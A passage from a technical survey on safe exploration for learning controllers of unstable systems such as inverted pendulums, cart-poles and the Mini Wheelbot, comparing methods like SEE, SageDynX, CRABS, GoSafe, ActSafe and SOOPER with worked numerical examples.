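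Replanning doesn't help in this case, because the pole was already beyond recovery when the plan began, and the old plan that the learner falls back on comes from the same wrong model. A program that compared measurements with predictions would detect the error almost at once, since the speeds differ by about 0.02 rad/s after the first hundredth of a second, but it would still be too late. A test for unexpected measurements, like the one Fisac and colleagues use on their quadrotor, protects the pole only if the first unexpected measurement comes while the pole can still recover. Small excursions therefore provide more safety than the proof suggests is needed, because they reveal a bad model while there is still enough torque to recover.

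A planned return also shows only that one path leads back from one state. It doesn't certify the states along that path, so the learner has to plan again for the next visit. But the data the learner brings back can enlarge the certified region, which shortens later returns. With an error bound of 0.01, a return from z = 2 takes 45 steps if the region ends at 0.62 and 25 if it ends at 1.5.

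## How fast should the safe region grow, and where does growth stop?

A learner can safely measure only the states it can return from, and it needs its model to identify them. Measurements from a larger safe region improve the model, which allows the region to grow further. Growth stops when a round of measurements no longer improves the model enough to add another state, which can happen well before the region includes every state the learner could return from.

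### What sets the pace

The worked pendulum shows how this loop behaves. Suppose the learner has measured every state up to z = R, including under full torque, so that its model is exact there. Beyond R it has no data, and it assumes only that the model's error in z' grows by at most ℓ per unit of z. With full inward torque at a new state z, the worst case is

z' = 3.81z − 9.81 + ℓ(z − R)

The learner can add every state where this is not positive, which moves the edge of the region to

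new R = (9.81 + ℓR)/(3.81 + ℓ)

It then measures the new states and repeats the calculation. The table starts from R = 0.6. The last column is for a program that stores the region in cells of width 0.1 and can add only whole cells.

| ℓ (per second) | Edge after 1 round | Edge after 10 rounds | Final edge with cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.57 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 2.50 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 1.2 |
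| 100 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.6 (no growth) |

Without cells, the edge approaches 2.57 for every ℓ, and a cautious value only increases the number of rounds. With cells, a round that would add less than one cell adds nothing. The next round then has no new data, so growth stops permanently.

If sensor noise leaves an error in z' even at measured states, the edge stops short of 2.57 for every ℓ, as it did with a fixed model error in the earlier reachability example. More rounds then help only if they reduce that error.

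### Safe Equilibrium Exploration

Yang, Zheng and Li build an algorithm around this loop in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their "equilibrium" is a region and a model where neither can improve the other any further, not a resting position of the pendulum.

Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE) uses a model that lists, for every state and torque on a grid, all the next states that are still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-torque pairs that respect the limits. For every pair in the zone, each possible next state must also be paired with at least one torque in the zone. The zone includes torques as well as states because only some torques are acceptable near its edge.

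1. **Find the largest feasible zone.** The program gives each pair a score G = γᴺ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and N is the number of steps until the system breaks a limit, if the model errors are as bad as possible and the controller responds as well as possible. It computes G by setting it to 1 wherever a limit is already broken and repeatedly replacing it elsewhere by γ times the max over possible next states of the min over torques of G. The zone consists of the pairs with G = 0, which never lead to a violation.
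2. **Measure every pair in the zone.** The observed next state replaces the list of possible ones.
3. **Remove impossible next states outside the zone.** If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, two pairs at distance d cannot lead to next states more than Ld apart.
4. **Repeat** until neither the zone nor the model changes.

For step 3, suppose a measured pair leads to cell 5 on a line of cells, and an unmeasured pair one cell away could lead to any of cells 3 to 9. With L = 3, the unmeasured pair must lead to a cell at most three away from cell 5, so the program can rule out cell 9. With L = 4, it can't rule out any of them.

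Yang and colleagues prove that the model only becomes more precise and the zone only grows, so the process must end on a finite grid. They also prove that a zone that is already the largest for its model can't grow unless the model improves outside it. Because all the data come from inside the zone, improving the model outside it requires some continuity assumption. The final zone may still be smaller than the true maximum, and exploration from one starting region is unlikely to reach separate safe regions.

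Doing step 3 exactly is NP-hard, because it requires checking whether each next state fits into some complete model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition everywhere. SEE instead compares pairs two at a time. This never removes a next state that the exact method would keep, but it may leave some impossible ones, which makes the zone smaller.

The pendulum in their experiment had a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and the time step was 0.3 seconds. Angles had to stay within 0.5 radians of zero and speeds within 2 rad/s. There were 441 grid states and seven possible torques. At the start, the model was exact near the centre and elsewhere allowed every next state within three cells of the true one. SEE stopped after 14 iterations without a violation, and its final zone covered 52% of the largest zone possible under the true equations. Yang and colleagues suggest that either the equilibrium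 is that small or the approximation in step 3 stopped growth early, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Small changes to the settings had large effects.

| Setting | Iterations | Share of the true maximum zone |
|---|---|---|
| Default, L = 3 | 14 | 52.1% |
| L = 4 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Initial error of four cells instead of three | 6 | 10.1% |
| Larger region where the model is exact at the start | 7 | 62.7% |
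| Smaller region where the model is exact at the start | 1 | 2.6% |

The drop was even steeper for a double integrator, which is essentially a mass pushed along a line. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. With L = 1.90, SEE found the entire zone in ten iterations, but with L = 2.00 it stopped after two and found only about 1% of it.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high L and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. This is hard to follow because measurements inside the zone can show that L is too low there, but not that it is too low further out.

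The experiment is better evidence about the loop than about unstable equilibria. In the printed equation, gravity pulls the pendulum towards θ = 0, so the equation describes a hanging pendulum. Even if the sign is a misprint, the motor is strong enough to hold the pendulum anywhere in the permitted range, since full torque accelerates it at 9 rad/s² and gravity at no more than about 7. The measurements were also free of noise, and SEE could start the system in any state.

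### Stopping at a tolerance

With noisy sensors, a learner can't wait until its model is exact, so it needs a tolerance at which to stop. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues let the engineer choose this tolerance, ε_d. Each plan has to be safe under every model that fits the data, as described earlier. Under at least one of these models, it must also pass through a state where the error bounds are at least ε_d wide. The algorithm runs the plan, refits the model and looks for another plan, stopping when none meets both conditions.

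The system may never reach the uncertain state, because the model that predicted it would may be wrong. But then the actual path departs from the planned one, and the departure is informative too. The proof shows that at least one measurement on the way has error bounds at least ε_c wide, provided that

ε_d = ε_c + L_w S(ε_c + η), where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹

Here H is the number of steps in the plan and η is a bound on the noise. L limits how fast the controlled motion can change between neighbouring states, and L_w does the same for the width of the error bounds.

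Under this formula, ε_d is much larger when the system is unstable. In each step of a hundredth of a second, the pendulum's z is multiplied by 1.039 without feedback and by 0.903 with u = −0.5z. With these factors as L, L_w = 0.05, ε_c = 0.01, no noise and a plan of 50 steps, ε_d is 0.40 without feedback and 0.02 with it. A width of 0.40 means an error of up to 0.20 either way, ten times the error that prevented any growth in the earlier grid example. To reduce ε_d to 0.02 without feedback, the learner would need an ε_c about 20 times smaller. The bound on the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 1/ε_c², so it would rise about 400-fold.

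With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a limit, learning ends after finitely many rounds, and by then the learner can verify essentially every plan that is truly safe by a margin ε and connected to the plans it started with. The guarantee requires no resets, but it does require known bounds on the noise, the RKHS norm and the Lipschitz constants, as well as a safe set within which the controller can steer from any state to any other.

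Prajapat and colleagues also give a version, SageDynX, that stops when the best reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward any plausible model allows, because further learning could then improve performance only slightly. If the task were only to keep the pole still, the learner would need to know little about states near z = 2.5, so it could stop long before its safe region reached the limit.

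No algorithm can make such learning cheap in the worst case. For a squared exponential kernel and n state variables, Prajapat and colleagues prove that the number of samples must be at least on the order of

(σ²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(n/2)

where σ is the noise level and B the norm bound. Halving the tolerance therefore takes more than four times as much data.

On a simulated pendulum, SageDynX stayed much closer to the best possible path than a controller that never updated its model. Although the paper calls the pendulum inverted, it started hanging down and had to stay at least 57 degrees away from upright. The program approximated the set of plausible models with 50 samples and left out the safety margin that the theory requires for this approximation.

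### Requiring good odds of safety and return

In the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, the engineer sets minimum probabilities of staying safe and of ending where a reset is possible, and the safe region's growth depends on how high these minimums are. Learning stops when the uncertainty about all controllers that meet both requirements falls below a chosen value.

When the safety threshold is high, borderline controllers need many runs before they can be admitted. Suppose a controller must be safe with a probability of at least 0.90. If its true probability is 0.99, the estimate can be off by up to 0.09. If it is 0.92, the estimate can be off by at most 0.02, which takes about 20 times as many independent runs. Until such controllers are admitted, the safe set may be unable to expand to safer ones beyond them.

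In the experiment, each learner had 1,000 iterations. The learner that required a probability of 90% for both safety and return explored only a small part of the range of controllers. The mean squared error of its safety predictions over the whole range was 0.70, compared with 0.52 at a threshold of 70%, 0.37 at 50% and 0.002 without thresholds. Most of the error at 90% probably comes from predicting that untried safe controllers are unsafe, rather than from the more dangerous opposite mistake, because the model predicts a safety probability near zero where it has no data.

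The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics as well as an initial safe controller. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the number of controllers the learner has to try grows like 1/η³, where η is the uncertainty at which it stops. But the proof requires on the order of N³ runs of each controller for N iterations. For 1,000 iterations, that is a billion runs per controller, times an unknown constant, whereas the experiment estimated probabilities from 200 simulated runs.

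The safety threshold also applies to each moment separately. A controller that keeps the pole inside the safe region with 90% probability at each moment may still let it leave at some point in far more than 10% of runs. If the pole can't recover from a fall, the relevant figure is the share of runs in which it ever leaves the region.

### Planning against sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) draws a finite number of possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it is safe under all of them. After each episode, the method clips every sampled model to the error bounds found so far, which keeps the samples consistent with the data.

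Exploration is also a constraint in this method, which requires the total uncertainty along the predicted run to exceed a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the learner uses it. Learning stops when no safe policy meets the requirement.

The safety proof needs one of the sampled models to be close to the truth, so the number of samples M must satisfy

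M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B is the norm bound on the error of the prior model, and φ is larger the closer the match has to be. For a pendulum with δ = 0.05 and φ = 1, this gives about 1,200 models if B is 2, 180,000 if B is 3 and 200 million if B is 4. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but a run with fewer samples loses the formal guarantee.

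With enough samples, the probability is at least 1 − 2δ that every episode is safe and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable through safe policies. An episode is safe if its *expected* cost stays below a limit, so if a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, the pole may still fall in one episode out of 20 on average. The learner also needs a reset after each episode.

Vignola and colleagues tested the method on swinging up a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, with five random seeds each. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that explored for three or five episodes before it started optimizing for reward.

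### Learning the certificate along with the policy

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) uses a neural network to learn the boundary of the safe region. Its barrier certificate is a function h that is at least zero at the starting state and negative at every forbidden state. From any state where h ≥ 0, the policy must lead to another such state, even with the worst error the model allows, so the system never leaves this region. This proves that the system avoids the forbidden states, but it doesn't prove that the pole returns to upright.

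Their algorithm, CRABS, alternates between collecting data in this region, refitting the model, retraining h and improving the policy. To retrain h, it searches for states where the condition fails worst and corrects h there. It also adds a penalty wherever the new h is lower than the old one. The penalty favors growth, but the region can still shrink if the condition requires it.

During exploration, the program tries random variations of the policy's action and uses one only if its worst predicted outcome stays in the region. The printed algorithm accepts outcomes with h as low as −1, but by the paper's definitions the limit should be 0.

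One of the tests closely resembles the problem of an upright pole with a weak motor. The policy earned the most reward by holding the pole at 24 degrees, the largest angle at which the motor could support it. In four runs each of this task and three other pendulum or cart-pole tasks, CRABS had no safety violations. The four comparison methods, which learn safety at least partly from failures, had at least 80 unsafe runs on the pendulum. One of them, soft actor-critic, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart-pole tasks.

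Luo and Ma also tried confining exploration to a region they designed by hand to exclude forbidden states, but this led to many violations because the policy could not always stay inside the region. The third condition on h ensures that a policy can always stay inside the safe region.

CRABS starts with a safe policy and assumes that the model's error bounds are valid. Its implementation estimates these bounds from the disagreement among several networks, which may all make the same mistake, and its search may miss the worst state. The absence of violations in experiments on small systems is strong evidence of safety, but these gaps mean it is not a proof.

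### The case for speed and the case for caution

A safe set that grows slowly needs more data, and with a grid or a strict threshold it can stop growing entirely. Measurements near the set's boundary usually help most to prevent this. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) starts its experiments near the boundary of the current safe set and lets an exploration policy act freely until the system is about to leave. It reports that the starting states and exploration policy largely determine how efficiently the set grows.

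Fast growth, by contrast, relies on extrapolation. Suppose the unmodelled cable from the earlier example pushes the pole outward at 1 rad/s², but only beyond z = 1.5, so the recovery limit is again 2.31. A learner with data up to 1.5 might extend its region to 2.5 in one update and take its next measurement at 2.4, where the pole can no longer be recovered.

A learner that extends its region by 0.2 at a time first meets the cable between 1.5 and 1.7. In each 0.01-second step, the speed then differs from the prediction by 0.01 rad/s, twice the sensor noise assumed earlier. After four steps, the average difference is four times its standard error, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Even if the motor were off during those steps, z would rise only from 1.7 to about 2.0, and full torque could still bring the pole back.

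But the small updates help only because this learner compares its measurements with its predictions and acts on the difference. Without that check, it would still drop the pole, only four updates later. Slow growth also doesn't reveal a fault that appears only at full torque, so the learner should test full torque near the vertical first.

Expanding the safe region cautiously adds little time on a pendulum. If each update needs 100 measurements, taken at 100 per second, four extra updates take four seconds. If each update instead requires a separate aircraft flight, the same caution adds four flights, and the engineer has a stronger reason to rely on extrapolation.

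It also makes sense to add a state to the region only if the learner can reach it safely from the current safe set and return, as *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does. That method computes a pessimistic and an optimistic version of the set. More data might still enlarge the region to include states that are only in the optimistic version.

### When the region should shrink

Many safety proofs require that the safe region never shrink, so methods such as the one in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* intersect each new error bound with the earlier ones.

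An error bound βσ can widen as data accumulate, because the multiplier β grows. If σ falls from 0.0050 to 0.0049 while β rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the bound widens from 0.0100 to 0.0108. The earlier bound is still valid, and a learner that dropped it would give up safe states unnecessarily.

Planning methods depend even more on regions that don't shrink. SageDynX can always continue its previous plan because that plan was safe for all the models it considered. It intersects the bounds, so new data can only remove models from that set, and the plan stays safe. If a model could re-enter the set of models, or if the safe set at the end of the plan could shrink, the old plan might no longer be valid and the system could have no way back to safety.

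Shrinking the safe set is easier when the system can be reset between runs. Brogat-Motte and colleagues recompute their set of eligible controllers from the latest bounds and always keep the initial controllers. A controller can lose its eligibility, but only between runs, when it isn't controlling the system.

The proofs assume that all the bounds contain the true values, in which case the bounds always overlap and no measurement falls outside them by more than the noise allows. If the bounds don't overlap, or a measurement falls too far outside them, either this is one of the rare failures the guarantee allows or one of its assumptions is false. Continuing to intersect the bounds would preserve the error, so the learner should shrink its safe region instead of expanding it. It should do the same after a change to the machine, such as a heavier payload or a lower torque limit, because the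 old bounds describe a different system.

Noise makes the decision less clear-cut. If the noise has a strict limit, one measurement beyond it is enough reason for the learner to give up most of its region. With Gaussian noise, a learner that takes thousands of measurements will see a few large deviations by chance, so it should repeat a suspicious measurement near the vertical before giving up that much.

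The direction of a model's error also affects safety. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be safe to use even if its predictions exclude the true next state, provided its worst prediction is at least as dangerous as the truth. If the pole returns upright faster than any plausible model predicts, the states involved are safer than expected. The learner still has to refit the model, because the same error could mean that other states are more dangerous than predicted.

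How far the safe region should shrink depends on which certificates used the refuted bound. Suppose the learner assumes a mass of 0.10 kg, which implies an input coefficient of 40, and allows for an error of 5 either way. It applies full torque for 0.01 s from upright. The model predicts a speed change of 0.129 to 0.166 rad/s, but the real pole's speed changes by 0.098 rad/s, which is below the predicted range by six times the sensor noise. The learner used the coefficient's bounds to certify every state it has added, so it should return to the starting region, where z is at most 0.62, and expand again with wider bounds.

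The pole should be inside the smaller region when this happens. In this test it is, because the pulse raises z only to about 0.1. If the learner had discovered the error at z = 2, it would have had to bring the pole back through states it could no longer certify.

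## Do the pendulum results carry over to hardware and larger systems?

The simulated pendulum is a good guide to how instability limits learning, but a poor guide to how much computation a larger machine needs. It has only two state variables, both measured exactly and without delay. Its friction never changes, and a program can easily put it back upright. Some of these simplifications matter mostly because the pole is unstable, while others would cause the same problems on a stable robot arm.

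### What the simulation leaves out

Delay matters more on an unstable system. Suppose the pendulum in the worked example is pushed and the motor stays off for d seconds before the controller responds. Because z grows during the delay, the pole is recoverable only if z is below 2.57e^(−3.81d) just after the push. A delay of 10 milliseconds lowers the limit from 2.57 to 2.47, and 50 milliseconds lowers it to 2.12.

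Delay reduces the recovery limit more for small robots. *The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a robot 13 cm tall that balances on one wheel and uses a second, heavy wheel to keep itself from falling sideways. Readings from its wheel sensors take up to 10 milliseconds to reach the control program. Treating the robot as a point mass at half its height gives a growth rate of about 12 per second, which is probably a little too high. At that rate, a 10-millisecond delay in responding to a push reduces the recovery limit by 12% instead of 4%. Software can make up for the delay by extrapolating from the last reading, but extrapolation can't predict a push.

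Friction in a real bearing changes with wear and temperature. If the worked pendulum's friction halves, its growth rate rises from 3.81 to 4.11 per second, and the fastest swing through the vertical that the motor can stop drops from 2.57 to 2.39 rad/s. A learner that had correctly certified a speed of 2.5 rad/s would now be wrong, and could not detect the error from its old data. Motor torque can also be inaccurate. On the Mini Wheelbot, it varied by up to 4% of the maximum as the motors turned, until Hose and colleagues measured the variation and cancelled most of it. On the pendulum, losing 4% of the maximum torque lowers the recovery limit by 4%.

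The 2017 theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues also assumes that sensors measure the full state, but the Mini Wheelbot has to estimate its tilt from four gyroscopes, four accelerometers and two wheel sensors. In the worked pendulum example, an error of one degree in the angle changes z by 0.09, so a learner whose estimate could be off by one degree has to stop 0.09 further from the limit.

Resets are a problem on any hardware. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that the 2017 method relies on manual resets at every time step. A stable robot can wait in place for a reset, but an unstable one has to keep balancing. The Mini Wheelbot avoids manual resets by standing up on its own. It either drives its lower wheel quickly under its body or spins up the other wheel and brakes hard, and the balancing controller takes over once the robot is within 30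 degrees of upright. This makes long series of trials practical, but only because the robot survives its falls.

### What a grid costs in more dimensions

Certifying a region cell by cell soon takes too long as state variables are added. The table assumes 100 cells per variable and a computer that checks a million cells per second.

| System | State variables | Cells | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
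| Pendulum | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Cart-pole or Furuta pendulum | 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| Mini Wheelbot | 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

A hundred cells per variable is optimistic, since the earlier Lyapunov example needed about 2,600 points for z alone. The number of cells depends on the number of variables, so a stable robot with ten variables would have the same problem. But instability affects how fine the grid has to be, because the Lyapunov function decreases least near the recovery limit.

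Delay also adds dimensions. If the motor applies each torque two steps late, the pendulum's future depends on its angle, its speed and the two torques not yet applied. A grid over all four has 100 million cells, as many as for a cart-pole.

A system's structure can reduce the number of cells. The Mini Wheelbot's balancing controller treats forward and sideways tilt separately, with four variables for each, so two separate grids would have 200 million cells in total. The certificate would have to include the interaction between the two motions, and any effect of turning, as model error. This approach is plausible for a robot standing still but much less so for one driving fast round a corner.

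Even without a certificate, ten variables take a lot of computation. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to imitate a planning controller that was too slow to run on the Mini Wheelbot. The network needed 3.5 million examples, which took 86,000 processor-core hours to compute. A grid of that many points would have fewer than five values per variable. The network worked well on the robot because it could interpolate between the examples, but so few points can't rule out a failure between them.

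### A backup controller on a real Furuta pendulum

In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) tested safe learning on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm, which Tokmak and colleagues also used. Their program tuned two of the controller's gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions.

GoSafe extends SafeOpt, which tries only settings that it predicts are safe. SafeOpt can therefore miss a better controller if unsafe settings separate it from the settings known to be safe. GoSafe can try settings beyond the unsafe ones because it monitors the pole during each trial and switches to a backup controller if necessary. To do this safely, it first has to learn which states a backup controller can recover from.

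1. **Tune the gains from one starting state.** This is ordinary SafeOpt, and it took 20 trials.
2. **Vary the starting state as well.** In each trial, the program records how close the pendulum came to its limits. A Gaussian process then predicts this margin for other combinations of gains and starting states. This stage took 100 trials.
3. **Try gains from the whole range.** During the trial, the program treats the pendulum's current state as if it were the start of a new trial. As long as some known gains would be safe from there, the trial continues. When the pendulum gets too close to the edge of this region, those gains take over.

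The third stage works only if the measured state determines what happens next. With a hidden delay, two trials could pass through the same measured angle and speed and still end differently, because different torque commands had been sent but not yet applied.

The program stopped most trials in the third stage early because the pendulum came too close to the edge of the region where a backup was known to work. Some of those gains might still have kept the pole up, because the backup took over whenever the predicted lower bound on the margin fell below 1. If the margin is in radians, as the printed limits suggest, a trial could continue only while the backup was predicted to keep both angles within about 33 degrees. GoSafe therefore records the trials it stopped and may repeat them once the region has grown.

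GoSafe eventually found a second safe range of gains, which performed slightly better than the first. The pole never dropped in several complete runs. Baumann and colleagues also tested a method that discourages probable failures but doesn't rule them out. In two runs, it found similarly good gains, once after 28 trials with 10 failures and once after 18 trials with 7 failures. It was faster partly because they had set it to generalise further from each trial. GoSafe ran 120 trials before its global search even began, which is reasonable on a fragile machine but a lot for a sturdy laboratory pendulum.

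The theorem behind GoSafe assumes a known bound on the norm and continuous monitoring. The experiment had no falls, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the multiplier for the error bounds was fixed at 3 and measurements arrived 50 times a second.

Slow sampling matters because the pole is unstable. If the pendulum in the worked example might receive full torque in the wrong direction between two measurements, a backup that checks 50 times a second has to take over by z = 2.19. At 1,000 checks a second, a rate Baumann and colleagues call typical in robotics, it could take over as late as z = 2.55.

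The number of gains is small because each one adds a dimension to the grid. Two gains and four state variables already make six dimensions, and dividing each into 100 gives a trillion cells. Baumann and colleagues suggest fixing the gains while the program explores starting states, which leaves four dimensions.

### Missing friction on a laboratory cart-pole

Xu and Tran's cart-pole experiments show that a model error that looks harmless in simulation can make a controller fail on hardware. Their controller trained on a linear model failed in three of five runs on the real cart-pole (see the first section). In simulations with the detailed laboratory model, it stabilised 20% of the starting states, compared with 57% for the controller trained on that model.

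To find the cause, Xu and Tran calculated how strongly each of 12 parameters affects the motion. Cart friction, which the linear model leaves out, ranked fifth with the controller trained on that model and ninth with the other controller. Hinge friction and motor inertia, which the linear model also leaves out, had little effect with either controller.

The linear model includes the drag from the motor but omits cart friction, which makes up about 41% of the total drag on the cart, based on the values in the paper. Xu and Tran regard this omission as one of the main reasons for the failures. They did not test this directly by adding the friction to the linear model and training again.

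The controller trained on the laboratory model balanced the real pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. It recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other, although the equations are symmetric.

In these percentages, a starting state counts as stabilised only if the pole was nearly upright in the last second of a 40-second run and the cart never moved more than 20 cm from the centre. A cart that starts at the centre at 10 m/s, the highest speed in the initial sampling range, covers 20 cm in about 0.02 seconds. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the narrow limit on the cart's position rather than to instability, and a longer track would change the figures. The hardware failures are better evidence about instability, because in at least one of them the pole fell while the controller was trying to balance it.

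### Replacing the safe set with a constraint

Grids of states and lists of safe controllers are impractical when the controller is a large neural network. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explicit set of safe policies. It adds a new policy if that policy is similar enough to one already in the set, and if the existing policy would keep its cost low enough even under the worst plausible model. But the networks used for camera-based tasks have 750,000 parameters, so no program could list the policies.

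The practical version therefore checks only the policy it is considering. It accepts a policy π if

max over plausible models f of J(π, f) ≤ d

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, such as the number of collisions, and d is the permitted cost. The safe set is now implicit, since it consists of whatever policies would pass this test. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, any policy that passes keeps its expected cost within the limit on the real system too. The change from an explicit to an implicit set therefore preserves the safety guarantee, as long as the program can find the worst model.

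In practice, As and colleagues have to use approximations, which carry no formal guarantee. With Gaussian processes, they simulate a limited number of possible trajectories and use the worst one. For camera images, they train several neural networks and add a penalty to the cost where the networks disagree, with a weight chosen by hand. The camera-based experiments also begin with 200,000 steps of data collection in which unsafe behaviour is not penalised. For an upright pole, which can fall within a second or so, this warm-up would be the most dangerous part of learning.

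The experiments nevertheless support planning for the worst model. On a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes, while a version that used only the average model incurred some. In camera-based navigation tasks, ActSafe broke the limits much less than the methods it was compared with, but performed slightly worse.

These experiments don't test recovery from a fall. Both pendulum tasks were swing-ups, with a safety limit on the pole's angular speed in one and on the cart's position in the other. In a larger demonstration, a simulated humanoid had to walk between obstacles, and falling counted against the safety limit. But a ready-made walking controller handled the unstable part of the problem, keeping the robot on its feet, so ActSafe only had to learn where to go. The results are about scaling to more variables and camera images.

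The number of episodes needed for the idealised version's guarantee also grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

Wendl and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ActSafe, avoid the unrestricted warm-up by starting with a trusted policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the further cost if it took the next action and then handed over to the trusted policy. If the total reaches the limit, the trusted policy takes over, much as in shielding.

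SOOPER was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second, and both the measurements and the car's response were delayed. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and roughly doubled its reward. This is useful evidence that such methods can cope with real delays, although a car, unlike an upright pole, can stop safely in most places.

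SOOPER's theorem assumes that the trusted policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. For a slow car, braking may come close. The assumption is much harder to meet for the pendulum, because the trusted controller would have to recover from every state from which the best policy can. The controller u = −1.5θ, for example, would not qualify. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

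### Learning on balancing robots in 2025 and 2026

Real data on fast, unstable robots are scarce, which is partly why *The Mini Wheelbot Dataset* (2026) was made. The paper notes that a linear model describes quadcopters, a common alternative, quite well. The Mini Wheelbot is harder to control because no control input can change its heading in the linear model. To turn on the spot, the robot has to use the gyroscopic effects of its spinning wheels, which appear only in the nonlinear equations.

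In the first learning experiment on this robot, Hose and colleagues tuned its balancing gains directly on hardware. In each trial, the robot stood up and tried to balance. A crash received a fixed penalty slightly worse than the score of a barely successful trial. The program found good gains with fewer failures than testing evenly spread settings, but some trials still failed.

The fine-tuning study began with settings that already worked. In 20 trials, which took 10 to 15 minutes, the program improved the swing-up of a real cart-pole and the turning of the Mini Wheelbot, where it adjusted 11 parameters. It did so consistently over five repetitions on each machine. Hose and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed parameters, so it doesn't yet account for wear.

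In the most ambitious of these experiments, the Mini Wheelbot learned to race (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026, *Learning to Race in Minutes*). Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot with an existing controller. After that, a learned policy commanded the motors directly. Between runs, a computing cluster refitted a model to the real data and trained the policy on runs simulated with that model rather than a physics simulator. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11, when it averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the initial controller. By then it had also learned to slide its wheel in fast corners.

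Because the robot's state is only an estimate, the model predicts the next estimate from a short history of earlier estimates and torques. This lets it learn the estimator's errors and delays along with the robot's motion. Using a history would also make a grid certificate even less practical, since three steps with ten state variables and two torques each contain 36 numbers.

These experiments show that a robot can learn within minutes near an unstable equilibrium despite real delays, estimated states and ten state variables. They provide much less evidence about safe expansion, because all three allowed crashes and penalised them afterwards, and none computed a region from which the robot was certain to recover. The racing result comes from a single training run, and Subhasish and colleagues don't report how often the robot crashed. Trimpe co-wrote all three papers as well as *GoSafe*,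 so most of this evidence comes from one research group and its collaborators.
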